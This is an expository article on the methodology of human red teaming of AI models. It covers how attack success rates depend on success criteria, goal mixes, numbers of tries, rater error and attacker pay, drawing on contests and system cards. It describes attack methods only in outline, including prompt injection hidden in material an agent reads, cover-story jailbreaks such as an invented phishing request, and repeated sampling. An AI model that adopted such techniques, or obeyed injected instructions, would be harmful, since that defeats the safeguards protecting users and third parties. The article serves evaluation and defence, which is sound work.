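# Human red teaming in AI safety evaluation: reproducibility, cost and the choice between crowdworkers and experts

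## What human red teaming is and what it would mean to repeat it

Red teaming an AI system means trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden output in order to find or measure its weaknesses. In human red teaming, people make the attempts. The term comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy to expose flaws in a plan, and cybersecurity specialists later adopted it for simulated break-ins (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). With generative AI, it usually means only typing prompts into a model, checking the output and trying again. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, notes that "attack" sometimes refers to what a criminal would do and sometimes to any stress test, including a check for bias or factual error.

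Human red teaming involves two jobs. An attacker writes inputs meant to make the system misbehave, and a rater judges whether, or how badly, an output is unsafe. Each output or conversation sent to a rater is called an item. The usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour.

### From instructions to a number

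*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at the AI developer Anthropic. The models tested are long obsolete, but the exercise shows the steps clearly. The researchers hired 324 American crowdworkers, people who take short paid tasks through online platforms, and told them to hold an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers got a short list of example topics but no definition of harm.

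Before starting, each attacker described the plan of attack in a sentence or two. At every turn the attacker saw two replies from the model, picked the more harmful one and continued from it. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end the attacker scored the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one task, which paid between $7.50 and $9.50 on the main platform. The team collected 38,961 attacks, and the attackers rated about 35% of them successful.

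Until then, only the attackers had rated their attacks. The researchers next drew 1,000 transcripts at random from two of the models and gave each one to three reviewers, who answered the same question on the same scale. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was low, at 0.32 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to yes or no. Leaving out the attacker's score raised agreement somewhat, which suggests that people who have just carried out an attack judge it a little differently from people who only read it.

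Attacking and rating can each move the final rate without any help from the other. A better attacker gets more failures out of the same model. A stricter rater finds more failures in the same transcripts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the effect of rating as a formula. Let α be the true share of outputs that break the rule, TPR the share of real violations that the rater catches, and FPR the share of harmless outputs that the rater wrongly flags. The rate one should expect to see is then

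TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their worked example, two systems are equally unsafe (α = 0.5) and the rater is 80% accurate on both, but the mix of errors differs. On the first system, the rater catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of harmless outputs, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, the rater catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of harmless outputs, so the measured rate is 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is clearly worse.

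In the Anthropic exercise, whether a trend appeared also depended on who or what scored the attacks. Using the attackers' own scores, Ganguli and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's size and how hard it was to attack. When an automated grader, itself a model, scored the conversations, the larger models trained on human feedback were harder to attack than the smaller ones. The grader was not neutral, since the researchers had trained those same models to score well with it.

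### Discovery and measurement

Whether this matters depends on what the red teaming is for. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from red teaming that produces rates for comparison. For an existence proof, one real failure is enough. If an attacker gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer has something to fix, even if the next hundred attackers fail. To check the finding, a second team needs the transcript and access to the same model, but it doesn't need to find the flaw independently.

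A red-teaming search that finds no flaw is weak evidence that none exists. SC Media reported in June 2026 on a public bug bounty for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws. About 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks the model across many kinds of request. Later testing can't undo the two finds, but a more skilled or more patient group could still find a universal jailbreak that these participants missed in the hours they spent.

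When red teaming is used for measurement, the claim is about a rate, usually compared with the rate for another model or the previous year. OpenAI made such a claim in September 2026, when it wrote that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, drawn partly from human red teaming. To support a claim like this, a second run needs to reproduce the rates, or at least the order of the models.

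One contest can serve for both discovery and measurement. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material, such as emails, web pages and code, that an AI agent would read while working for somebody else. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked on the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks succeeded at least once against every model, a discovery that no later run can undo. It also reports that the models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, which is a measurement.

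The second conclusion is more reliable for large differences between models than for small ones. The rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. However, attackers chose freely which model to attack and for how long, and a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the totals. Differences in who attacked which model could easily explain a gap between 2% and 3%, but it is hard to explain a seventeenfold gap that way.

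Developers, outside evaluators and governments all use results like these. In a 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic cited its model's record low score on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the contest. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose how they test those models adversarially, as Singh and colleagues note. More obligations may follow, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid open questions about the state of the science.

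A current example is Gray Swan's public contest of 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives break rates per attempt for 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Comparing that 0.3% with the 0.5% from the earlier contest cannot show progress, because the challenge and the models had both changed.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and what can change

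The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement science, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place stay the same, and the repeats are close together in time. A red teaming evaluation is repeatable if running it again under the same conditions gives the same result.

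Reproducibility means getting the same result when a condition changes, such as the team, the population the raters come from, or the date. JCGM defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision under conditions that include different places, operators and measuring systems. It adds that a specification should say, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not. An evaluation is therefore reproducible only with respect to particular changes, such as different raters or a gap of six months.

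Strict repeatability is probably out of reach when the operators are human attackers, because an attacker who has spent a week on a model comes back knowing what works. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants in their contest could carry a successful strategy from one model to the next. The size of the effect on the success rate is less clear. In the same contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts from beginning to end, so whatever individuals learned did not visibly raise the overall rate.

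Between one run and the next, any of the following can differ:

- The attackers. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers in the Anthropic exercise produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more effective than others. Ganguli and colleagues found that their main comparisons held up after they adjusted for this. But Anthropic's own staff, attacking informally, found a type of attack missing from the published data: asking the model to play a malevolent character.
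- The raters. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, warn in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) that without written scoring rules two reviewers can disagree about the same conversation. Even the order of reading matters. Their graders score the request before they see the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious.
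- The instructions. Nobody in the Anthropic exercise tried to get malicious code out of the models, although the training data included code. The researchers had not mentioned the possibility. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, argue more generally that evaluators construct what counts as harmful through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics.
- The model version and its settings. A product can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic dealt with some child-safety problems largely by editing the standing instructions that its chat website gives the model, so a team testing through the website before and after that edit would have tested two different systems.
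- Random sampling. A model usually draws its reply at random from many possible ones, so the same prompt can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday with nothing altered. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for a prompt that works once in a hundred tries: over 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.
- The date. Attack techniques improve and spread. Dziemian and colleagues cite defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% that newer attacks, adapted to the defence, bypass easily.

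### One conversation, two teams

An invented case shows how these differences add up. Suppose an evaluator, Team A, wants to know how often an assistant will write a phishing email, a fraudulent message that tricks people into giving up their passwords. It hires crowdworkers and lets them use any cover story. One of them, Ana, asks for the email outright, and the assistant refuses. She then says that she trains hospital staff to recognise fraud and needs a realistic sample. The assistant writes a convincing notice from a payroll department, with the link left blank and a few tips on spotting fakes, and Ana gives herself a 4.

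Team B then tries to obtain the same result. If its instructions forbid false identities, nobody sends Ana's second message and the item is a plain refusal. Even if the instructions match, the attacker may behave differently. Ben, who earns a fixed fee per conversation, accepts the first refusal and moves on to the next conversation. A professional penetration tester, whose job is breaking into systems with the owner's permission, might go further than Ana and get the assistant to tailor the email to a named employee.

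Suppose Team B avoids this problem by sending Ana's exact words, and the assistant writes the email 30% of the time and otherwise refuses. With one reply per turn, Team B has a 30% chance of seeing a success. With two replies to choose from, as in the Anthropic interface, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the developer has updated the assistant in the meantime, Ana's story may produce only the tips.

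Team A then shows Ana's conversation to three raters and counts a score of 3 or more as a vote for success. One rater gives it a 4 because a criminal could use the email as it stands. Another gives it a 1 because the stated purpose is legitimate and the link is missing. The third gives it a 3, so the majority makes it a success. Team B has a written rule to ignore cover stories, which should push its raters towards yes. But its raters are security researchers, and they vote no because they think a generic payroll notice gives a criminal almost nothing new.

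Team A runs 200 conversations, counts 30 successes and publishes a rate of 15%. Team B runs 200 of its own. If ten borderline conversations like Ana's count as failures instead of successes and the other results are the same, Team B publishes 10%. Chance alone could account for that difference. If the true rate is 15% and the 200 conversations are independent, about 95% of runs would produce a rate between 10% and 20%. The spread would be wider if a few attackers wrote most of the conversations.

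The two percentages alone don't show whether the assistant improved, the raters were more lenient, or the gap arose by chance in sampling. Team B could settle part of the question with little extra work by having its own raters score Team A's 200 conversations, provided Team A kept the transcripts. If they also arrive at 10%, the difference in raters is enough to explain the gap.

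## Fixing what the attack success rate is meant to measure

Team A's 15% and Team B's 10% can contradict each other only if both teams set out to measure the same thing. In their January 2026 paper, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many red teaming comparisons don't meet this condition. They treat an attack success rate as a statistical estimate, which a team computes from a sample to learn about an unknown quantity called the estimand. Here the estimand is the probability that an attack of a given kind succeeds against a given system. Nobody can judge whether a team's percentage is accurate until the team has defined that probability.

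The definition of what an attack success rate measures has three parts. The success criterion is the written rule for what counts as a successful attack. The distribution of attack goals is what attackers try to obtain, such as phishing emails or bomb recipes, and how often each goal comes up. The conditions of attack are everything else that governs the attempt, including the attackers' knowledge and tools, the number of tries and the model's settings.

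Chouldechova and colleagues then give two requirements for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures the probability its team defined. They use the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment. If the researchers followed the patients on the new drug for two years and the others for three, the comparison would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients would not help. If they followed everyone for three years but recorded some deaths wrongly, the rates would lack measurement validity.

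The phishing teams' comparison lacked coherence because Team B told its raters to ignore cover stories and Team A did not. Copying Team A's procedure exactly would not guarantee a fair comparison either. If a developer trains a new model on last year's test prompts, the same test no longer measures the same thing. Sometimes a fair comparison requires different procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs prompts in both English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech for both.

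### What counts as a success

Researchers often don't state what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on an automated grader to judge harm.

Evaluators must decide whether an attack succeeds whenever the model complies, or only when the output could also cause harm. In one test by Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The model complied, but hardly anyone would believe the story. The researchers varied their rule with the severity of the request. They counted a list of steps for weapons or hacking as a success even if the steps would not work, but required fake news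 to be plausibly harmful.

The cutoff on a rating scale is also part of the success criterion. When Wan and colleagues had an automated grader score responses from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes human red teaming under a much stricter rule, which required attackers to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight target questions. An answer counted only if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Ana's phishing email would not have counted, however convincing, because it answered only one request.

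Disagreement about the criterion can have large consequences. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials received reports in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described the finding as potentially narrow and non-universal. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it from the public. The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

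Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily someone can find it. The score depends on the date, which affects reproducibility. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The finding would have been serious before then, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A second team that applies such a scale later needs to know which tools the first team used as its baseline.

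### Which goals the attackers pursue

A test prompt can look harmful because of its category even if it contains no forbidden request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, these prompts were counted as successful attacks between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Some were requests for tips on using adult dating apps or for an explanation of how adult websites sell subscriptions, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

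The political prompts had a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten with OpenAI's policy as it probably stood at the time. A helpful answer would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt, been borderline for seven and clearly complied for two. Several prompts asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, so a model could answer "yes, tell me more" without producing any. Chu and colleagues had nonetheless reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented these rates as a failure to enforce the policy.

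Harmless prompts can push the attack success rate in either direction. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts are harmless, and a model answers all 20 of them along with 8 of the 80 harmful ones. If any helpful answer counts as a success, the rate is 28%. If only policy violations count, the rate is 8%, because the harmless prompts stay in the total but can never produce a success. Removing the harmless prompts raises it to 10%. More careful raters cannot fix this, so someone has to check the prompts against the success criterion before the attacks begin.

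The attack success rate depends on the mix of goals, even when every prompt is sound. If an assistant complies with 30% of phishing requests and 1% of weapons requests, its attack success rate is 15.5% on an even mix and 27.1% on a mix of nine phishing requests to one weapons request. Comparing the two categories is also risky because one set of prompts may be harder. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest the mix of harmful requests that a system's real users send as one reference point. When human attackers choose their own topics, as in the 2022 Anthropic exercise, the mix reflects their interests, and another group could produce a different one.

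### How the number of tries changes the rate

Suppose one try at a goal succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 20 tries and 63% in 100. An evaluator could therefore correctly report an attack success rate of 1%, 18% or 63% for the same model and goals, depending on how many tries the rate covers.

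Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method, which varies the model's generation settings, succeeded on 89% of goals, while an older method, which adds a computer-generated string to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. The older method got one response per goal. The new one got eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392, and counted as successful if the most promising response succeeded. As the previous section showed, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try is almost certain to succeed at least once in 392 tries.

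The researchers then reran the experiment on the same family of models, Llama 2. With one response per goal, the 13-billion-parameter chat model's success rate stayed at about 20% under almost every setting. With the best of 49 responses, it rose with temperature, the setting that makes replies more random. At high temperatures many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more prompts went from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance adds up over 49 tries. In a further test, sending unmodified prompts 50 times at high temperature succeeded on 83% of goals. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The graders were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but repetition clearly accounts for much of the success that had seemed to come from clever prompts.

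The formula assumes that every goal has the same p, which is rarely true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With a uniform p of 4.7%, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The observed rates are lower because some attacks almost never work, even when repeated. If half of all goals have p = 0.02 and the other half p = 0, the average is 0.01, but 100 attempts succeed on 43% of goals instead of the 63% that the formula predicts from the average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting p vary from goal to goal. Converting a one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate therefore requires results for each goal, not just the average.

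Some developers publish both kinds of rate. The table shows results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The attacks hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. Professional red teamers wrote the browser attacks, and an automated tool made the coding attacks.

| Model and test | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
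|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser (July) | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser (September) | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding (September) | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (September) | 200 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 (68%) |

In the coding test, Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 if one counts successes per attempt, but only slightly more robust if one counts them per scenario. Which count is better depends on the threat. The per-scenario count is better for assessing the risk from a criminal who needs only one success and can keep trying, while the per-attempt count is more useful to a company that expects one malicious email per task.

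*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter measure, which counts a goal as met only if all k tries succeed. The probability of that is pᵏ. Ana's cover story, which worked 30% of the time, has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries and a 0.24% chance of working all five times.

### Attackers with different amounts of time

The number of tries a human attacker makes depends largely on working hours. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker making 12 tries an hour has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in one hour and a 62% chance in eight. But people's tries are not independent. The chance per try may rise when an attacker reads a refusal and changes tactics, or fall when they run out of ideas, so no formula reliably converts a one-hour result into an eight-hour one.

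If testers have enough time, the success rate may stop distinguishing between models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose specialists look for universal jailbreaks. They broke every system they tested, but the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A one-hour evaluation would have recorded the earlier model as broken and the later one as secure, while an eight-hour evaluation would have recorded both as broken.

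The time an attacker takes to first succeed is more informative than a yes or no. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures it with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. An attacker who stops after three hours without success is recorded as "not yet successful at three hours", with no assumption about what would have happened in the fourth. Researchers can also count attempts. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 red teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, and the researchers recorded the average number of attempts before a violation. They hid the level from the attackers and randomised the order, so expectations and practice were less likely to favour one level.

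Attackers' hours are hard to measure, particularly when people work from home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated them from logs. It divided time into blocks of fixed length and counted a person as working in any block with at least one query. It used the block length that best matched the hours people reported in a survey, and acknowledged that people may have overstated those hours.

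How much attacking a red teamer can do in an hour also depends on tools and rules. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after one model refused a dangerous request, the UK institute's team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, which a crowdworker typing by hand could not do. Account bans slow attackers down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes letting the red team keep its accounts, telling members when they would have lost one, and adding the time that a separate team needs to get around a ban. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) converts effort into money by estimating what an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak. Where its tests found none, it gives a lower bound of $14,200 at 95% confidence.

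The choice of attacker can reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic's September card includes a second coding test with the same 40 scenarios and 200 tries per scenario, but a stronger version of the automated tool. The success rate per attempt rose from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 in the first test and better in the second. In both tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request. In the July card, Opus 5's rate was only 0.56% in a coding test of the same size. The September tests allowed older models to take over, and Opus 4.8 handled 57% of Opus 5's requests, which probably explains much of the increase to 2.68%.

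An attack that almost always works reveals little about how models differ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes two hypothetical procedures. The first succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attack is good evidence of safety. The second succeeds against 90% of both, so a failed attack is no evidence of safety. A team that wants to compare models therefore needs a pilot run to find a level of attacker skill and time at which some attacks succeed and some fail.

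### How rating errors distort the rate

So far the raters have applied the criterion perfectly. When they make mistakes, the formula from the previous section applies. It adds the real successes that raters recognise to the false alarms:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Subtracting α from the measured rate gives its error, FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α, which is false alarms minus misses. This explains how the two equally unsafe systems in that section, both with α = 0.5, could score 46% and 60%. For the system that scored 46%, false alarms made up 8% of all outputs and misses 12%, so the rate was 4 points too low. For the other, false alarms made up 15% and misses 5%, so the rate was 10 points too high. False alarms and misses add up to 20% of outputs in both cases, so the rater was 80% accurate on each system. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show that a comparison is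 fair, and evaluators need the TPR and FPR for each system.

For rare harms, false alarms dominate. With α = 0.02, TPR = 0.90 and FPR = 0.05, the expected rate is

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%.

Out of 1,000 outputs, raters flag 67, of which 18 are real successes and 49 are false alarms. The published rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, even though the raters catch nine in ten real successes and flag only 5% of harmless outputs. They would report 5% for a perfectly safe system. A system with twice the true success rate (α = 0.04) would score 8.4%, so doubling the true rate raises the published rate by only about a quarter.

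If a team knows its raters' error rates, it can solve the equation for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the rare-harm example, it gives the correct rate, (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02. But the team has to estimate TPR and FPR from outputs whose correct label it already knows, and small errors in those estimates can change the result substantially. Estimating FPR at 4% gives a corrected rate of 3.1%, while estimating it at 6% gives 0.8%. Testing 500 outputs known to be harmless would leave a margin of error of about two percentage points on FPR, and reducing that to half a point would take about 7,300. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when raters struggle to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, the denominator is 0.10,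 which multiplies any error in the measured rate by ten.

For a rare harm, it is usually cheaper to review every flagged output a second time, which in the example means 67 reviews per 1,000 outputs. If the second review is accurate, it removes the 49 false alarms and leaves a rate of 1.8%, close to the true 2%. It does not catch the two successes that the first raters missed, so a sample of the unflagged outputs needs checking as well.

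### When the aim is discovery

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming for discovery from their argument because it need not produce a measurement. A fixed distribution of goals could even hinder discovery, since an attacker who notices something strange should be free to pursue it. The success criterion still matters for judging whether an attack worked. For example, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 because some of the outputs came from a different source and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

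When a red team finds no harmful output, the result is evidence about the harm rate only if the team has fixed the test conditions, and even then the strength of that evidence depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other, after 520 independent prompts with no harmful output. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

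## Hiring people to attack: crowdworkers, specialists and open contests

To get attacks carried out, evaluators usually pay crowdworkers by the task, pay specialists for their time, or hold a contest or bounty that pays for successful attacks. These options differ in price, in the attackers' skill, and in what the payment encourages people to do.

### Crowdworkers paid by the task

Ganguli and colleagues published unusually detailed information about the workers in their 2022 exercise at Anthropic. Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 17 from the freelancing platform Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers were paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. At that rate, all 38,961 attacks would have cost $58,000 to $74,000, which is consistent with the researchers' own figure of at least $60,000. Workers could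 finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. At ten or more conversations an hour, the whole collection took at most about 3,900 hours.

Attackers' pay was a small part of the budget. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and the cost of training and running the models raised the total at least tenfold. Doubling the attackers' pay would therefore have added at most about a tenth to the total. Wages matter more to an outside evaluator, who doesn't have to train the model.

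The cost of a successful attack is harder to estimate. At the 35% success rate the attackers reported, each success cost $4.30 to $5.40. But 17,739 of the attacks, or 46%, went to one of the twelve models, a large one protected only by a prompt with examples of good behaviour. The researchers wanted extra data from it to train an automated grader. If they had spread the attacks evenly, the success rate and the cost per success could have been quite different.

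Paying by the task also encourages speed. Some workers wrote one sentence with two blanks and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in, and each version paid as much as a carefully planned conversation. A hundred near-copies count as a hundred attempts in an attack success rate, so a single template can raise or lower the rate while revealing almost nothing new about the model. Removing exact duplicates, as Dziemian and colleagues did with their contest data, would not catch these attacks because each differs by a word or two.

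Nearly 39,000 attacks still left gaps, notably in malicious code and role-play. Some workers asked the model for help making bombs or illegal drugs, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from a useless one. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such topics.

The researchers also knew little about the attackers, only 115 of whom completed a demographic survey. About two-thirds of these respondents had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population, and none was under 25. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check whether workers' backgrounds affected which attacks they chose or how well those attacks worked.

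Crowdworkers still do adversarial testing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists it among the tasks the company gives to workers on data platforms.

### When a few people make most of the attacks

In the 2022 exercise, about 50 workers made most of the attacks, roughly 620 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. Anyone who repeated the exercise would recruit different prolific workers, and that alone could change the success rate.

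If 50 workers split 80% of the attacks equally and another 274 split the rest equally, the 324 workers average out individual differences about as well as 77 equal contributors would. This effective number of contributors is 1/Σw², where w is each worker's share of the attacks. It would be lower if the shares within each group were unequal.

If workers' personal success rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance in which workers were recruited would give the overall rate a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points. The margin would be about 1.6 points if all 324 workers had made the same number of attacks. A standard formula that treats the 38,961 attacks as independent gives a margin of only 0.5 points, which is far too small.

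Capping the number of attacks per worker is therefore an easy way to make a rate more repeatable, but it is a poor idea when the aim is discovery, because the most persistent attackers may be the ones who find something new.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific or unusually skilled workers had distorted their comparisons between models. They had assigned workers to models at random and hidden which model each worker faced. They then fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline, so that an AI model did not look weak merely because skilled people had attacked it. It also adjusted for the platform and for how harmful the worker's stated plan was. The main results held, which is good evidence for the differences between the AI models, but the check does not show what success rate another 324 workers would have produced.

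Changing how attacks were scored made more difference to the results than adjusting for differences between workers. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones looked harder to attack according to the automated grader, but not according to the attackers' own ratings. The other types of model showed no clear trend with size on either measure. The grader was a preference model trained on workers' choices between more and less harmful replies, and the researchers used its worst score in each conversation.

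The two measures did agree that some systems were especially hard to attack. These systems generated 16 replies and showed the attacker only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The attackers' judgments are important here because the preference model was scoring replies it had selected itself.

### Contests and bounties

A contest can attract hundreds of attackers without paying most of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, with a prize pool of $171,800. At Anthropic's 2022 rates, the same money would have paid for 90,000 to 115,000 crowdworker attacks.

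The organisers offered prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for quantity and speed, and for being the first to break a model. A prize for quantity encourages attackers to repeat a method that already works, while a prize for the first break encourages them to try models that nobody has broken yet. Contests with the same models but different prizes could therefore produce different success rates.

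OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, after attackers had practised on the other models for some time. According to the paper, this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. A fairer design would make every model available from the start.

*APort Vault* (2026) describes a much smaller contest that shows how cheap this approach can be. Participants tried to persuade an AI payment agent to send money to a forbidden recipient. The contest had five levels of increasing difficulty, with prizes of $500, $1,000 and $5,000 for the last three, and drew 4,371 usable attacks. If participants had won every prize, the cost would have been $1.49 per attack, almost exactly what Anthropic paid crowdworkers. Nobody won the $5,000, so the organisers paid at most $1,500 in prizes, or 34 cents per attack. These figures exclude the cost of building and running the contest, and most participants' unpaid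 hours.

The same contest also shows why organisers can't easily repeat one. It ran from March to August 2026, but 97.7% of the attacks came in the first week and only 99 in the months that followed. An organiser who reopens a contest can offer the same prizes and tasks but can't bring back the same participants.

Skill varies widely among the people who enter open contests. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 217 active players, about 98% solved the introductory task but only about 34% solved the last of the 11 tasks. An evaluator who hired one of these players at random would have about a one-in-three chance of getting somebody who had solved the hardest task. With five hires, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 87%. Some of the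 players who didn't solve it may have run out of time or interest, so the figures measure persistence as well as skill.

Contest results also depend on whom and what the organisers count. In the HackerOne contest, 34% of the participants counted solved the last task, but that is only 15% of the 504 people who registered. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a bounty in which some participants might have used their free access for something other than red teaming. Its total of red teaming queries therefore includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the safety filter. This is a sensible way to exclude ordinary use, but it could also exclude an attacker who was very good at avoiding the filter.

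Dziemian and colleagues distinguish between *chats*, in which a participant tries an attack and sees the reply, and *submissions*, in which the participant asks for the result to be judged. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The rate is higher for submissions because participants could see the reply first and choose not to submit obvious failures. They could also overlook a success and never submit it, so the number of successes depends partly on their judgement.

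When a system is very hard to break, paying only for success may also drive away participants who see no prospect of a prize, just when the evaluator needs more effort to show that the system is secure. Anthropic ran into this problem with a private bounty on Claude Fable 5, according to the model's *System Card* (June 2026). The bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful, so Anthropic continued the work with hourly pay to keep participants engaged.

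Singh and colleagues, who observed three public events, argue that such events also teach people how generative AI fails. An event with that purpose should welcome beginners, but a low success rate among beginners is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do.

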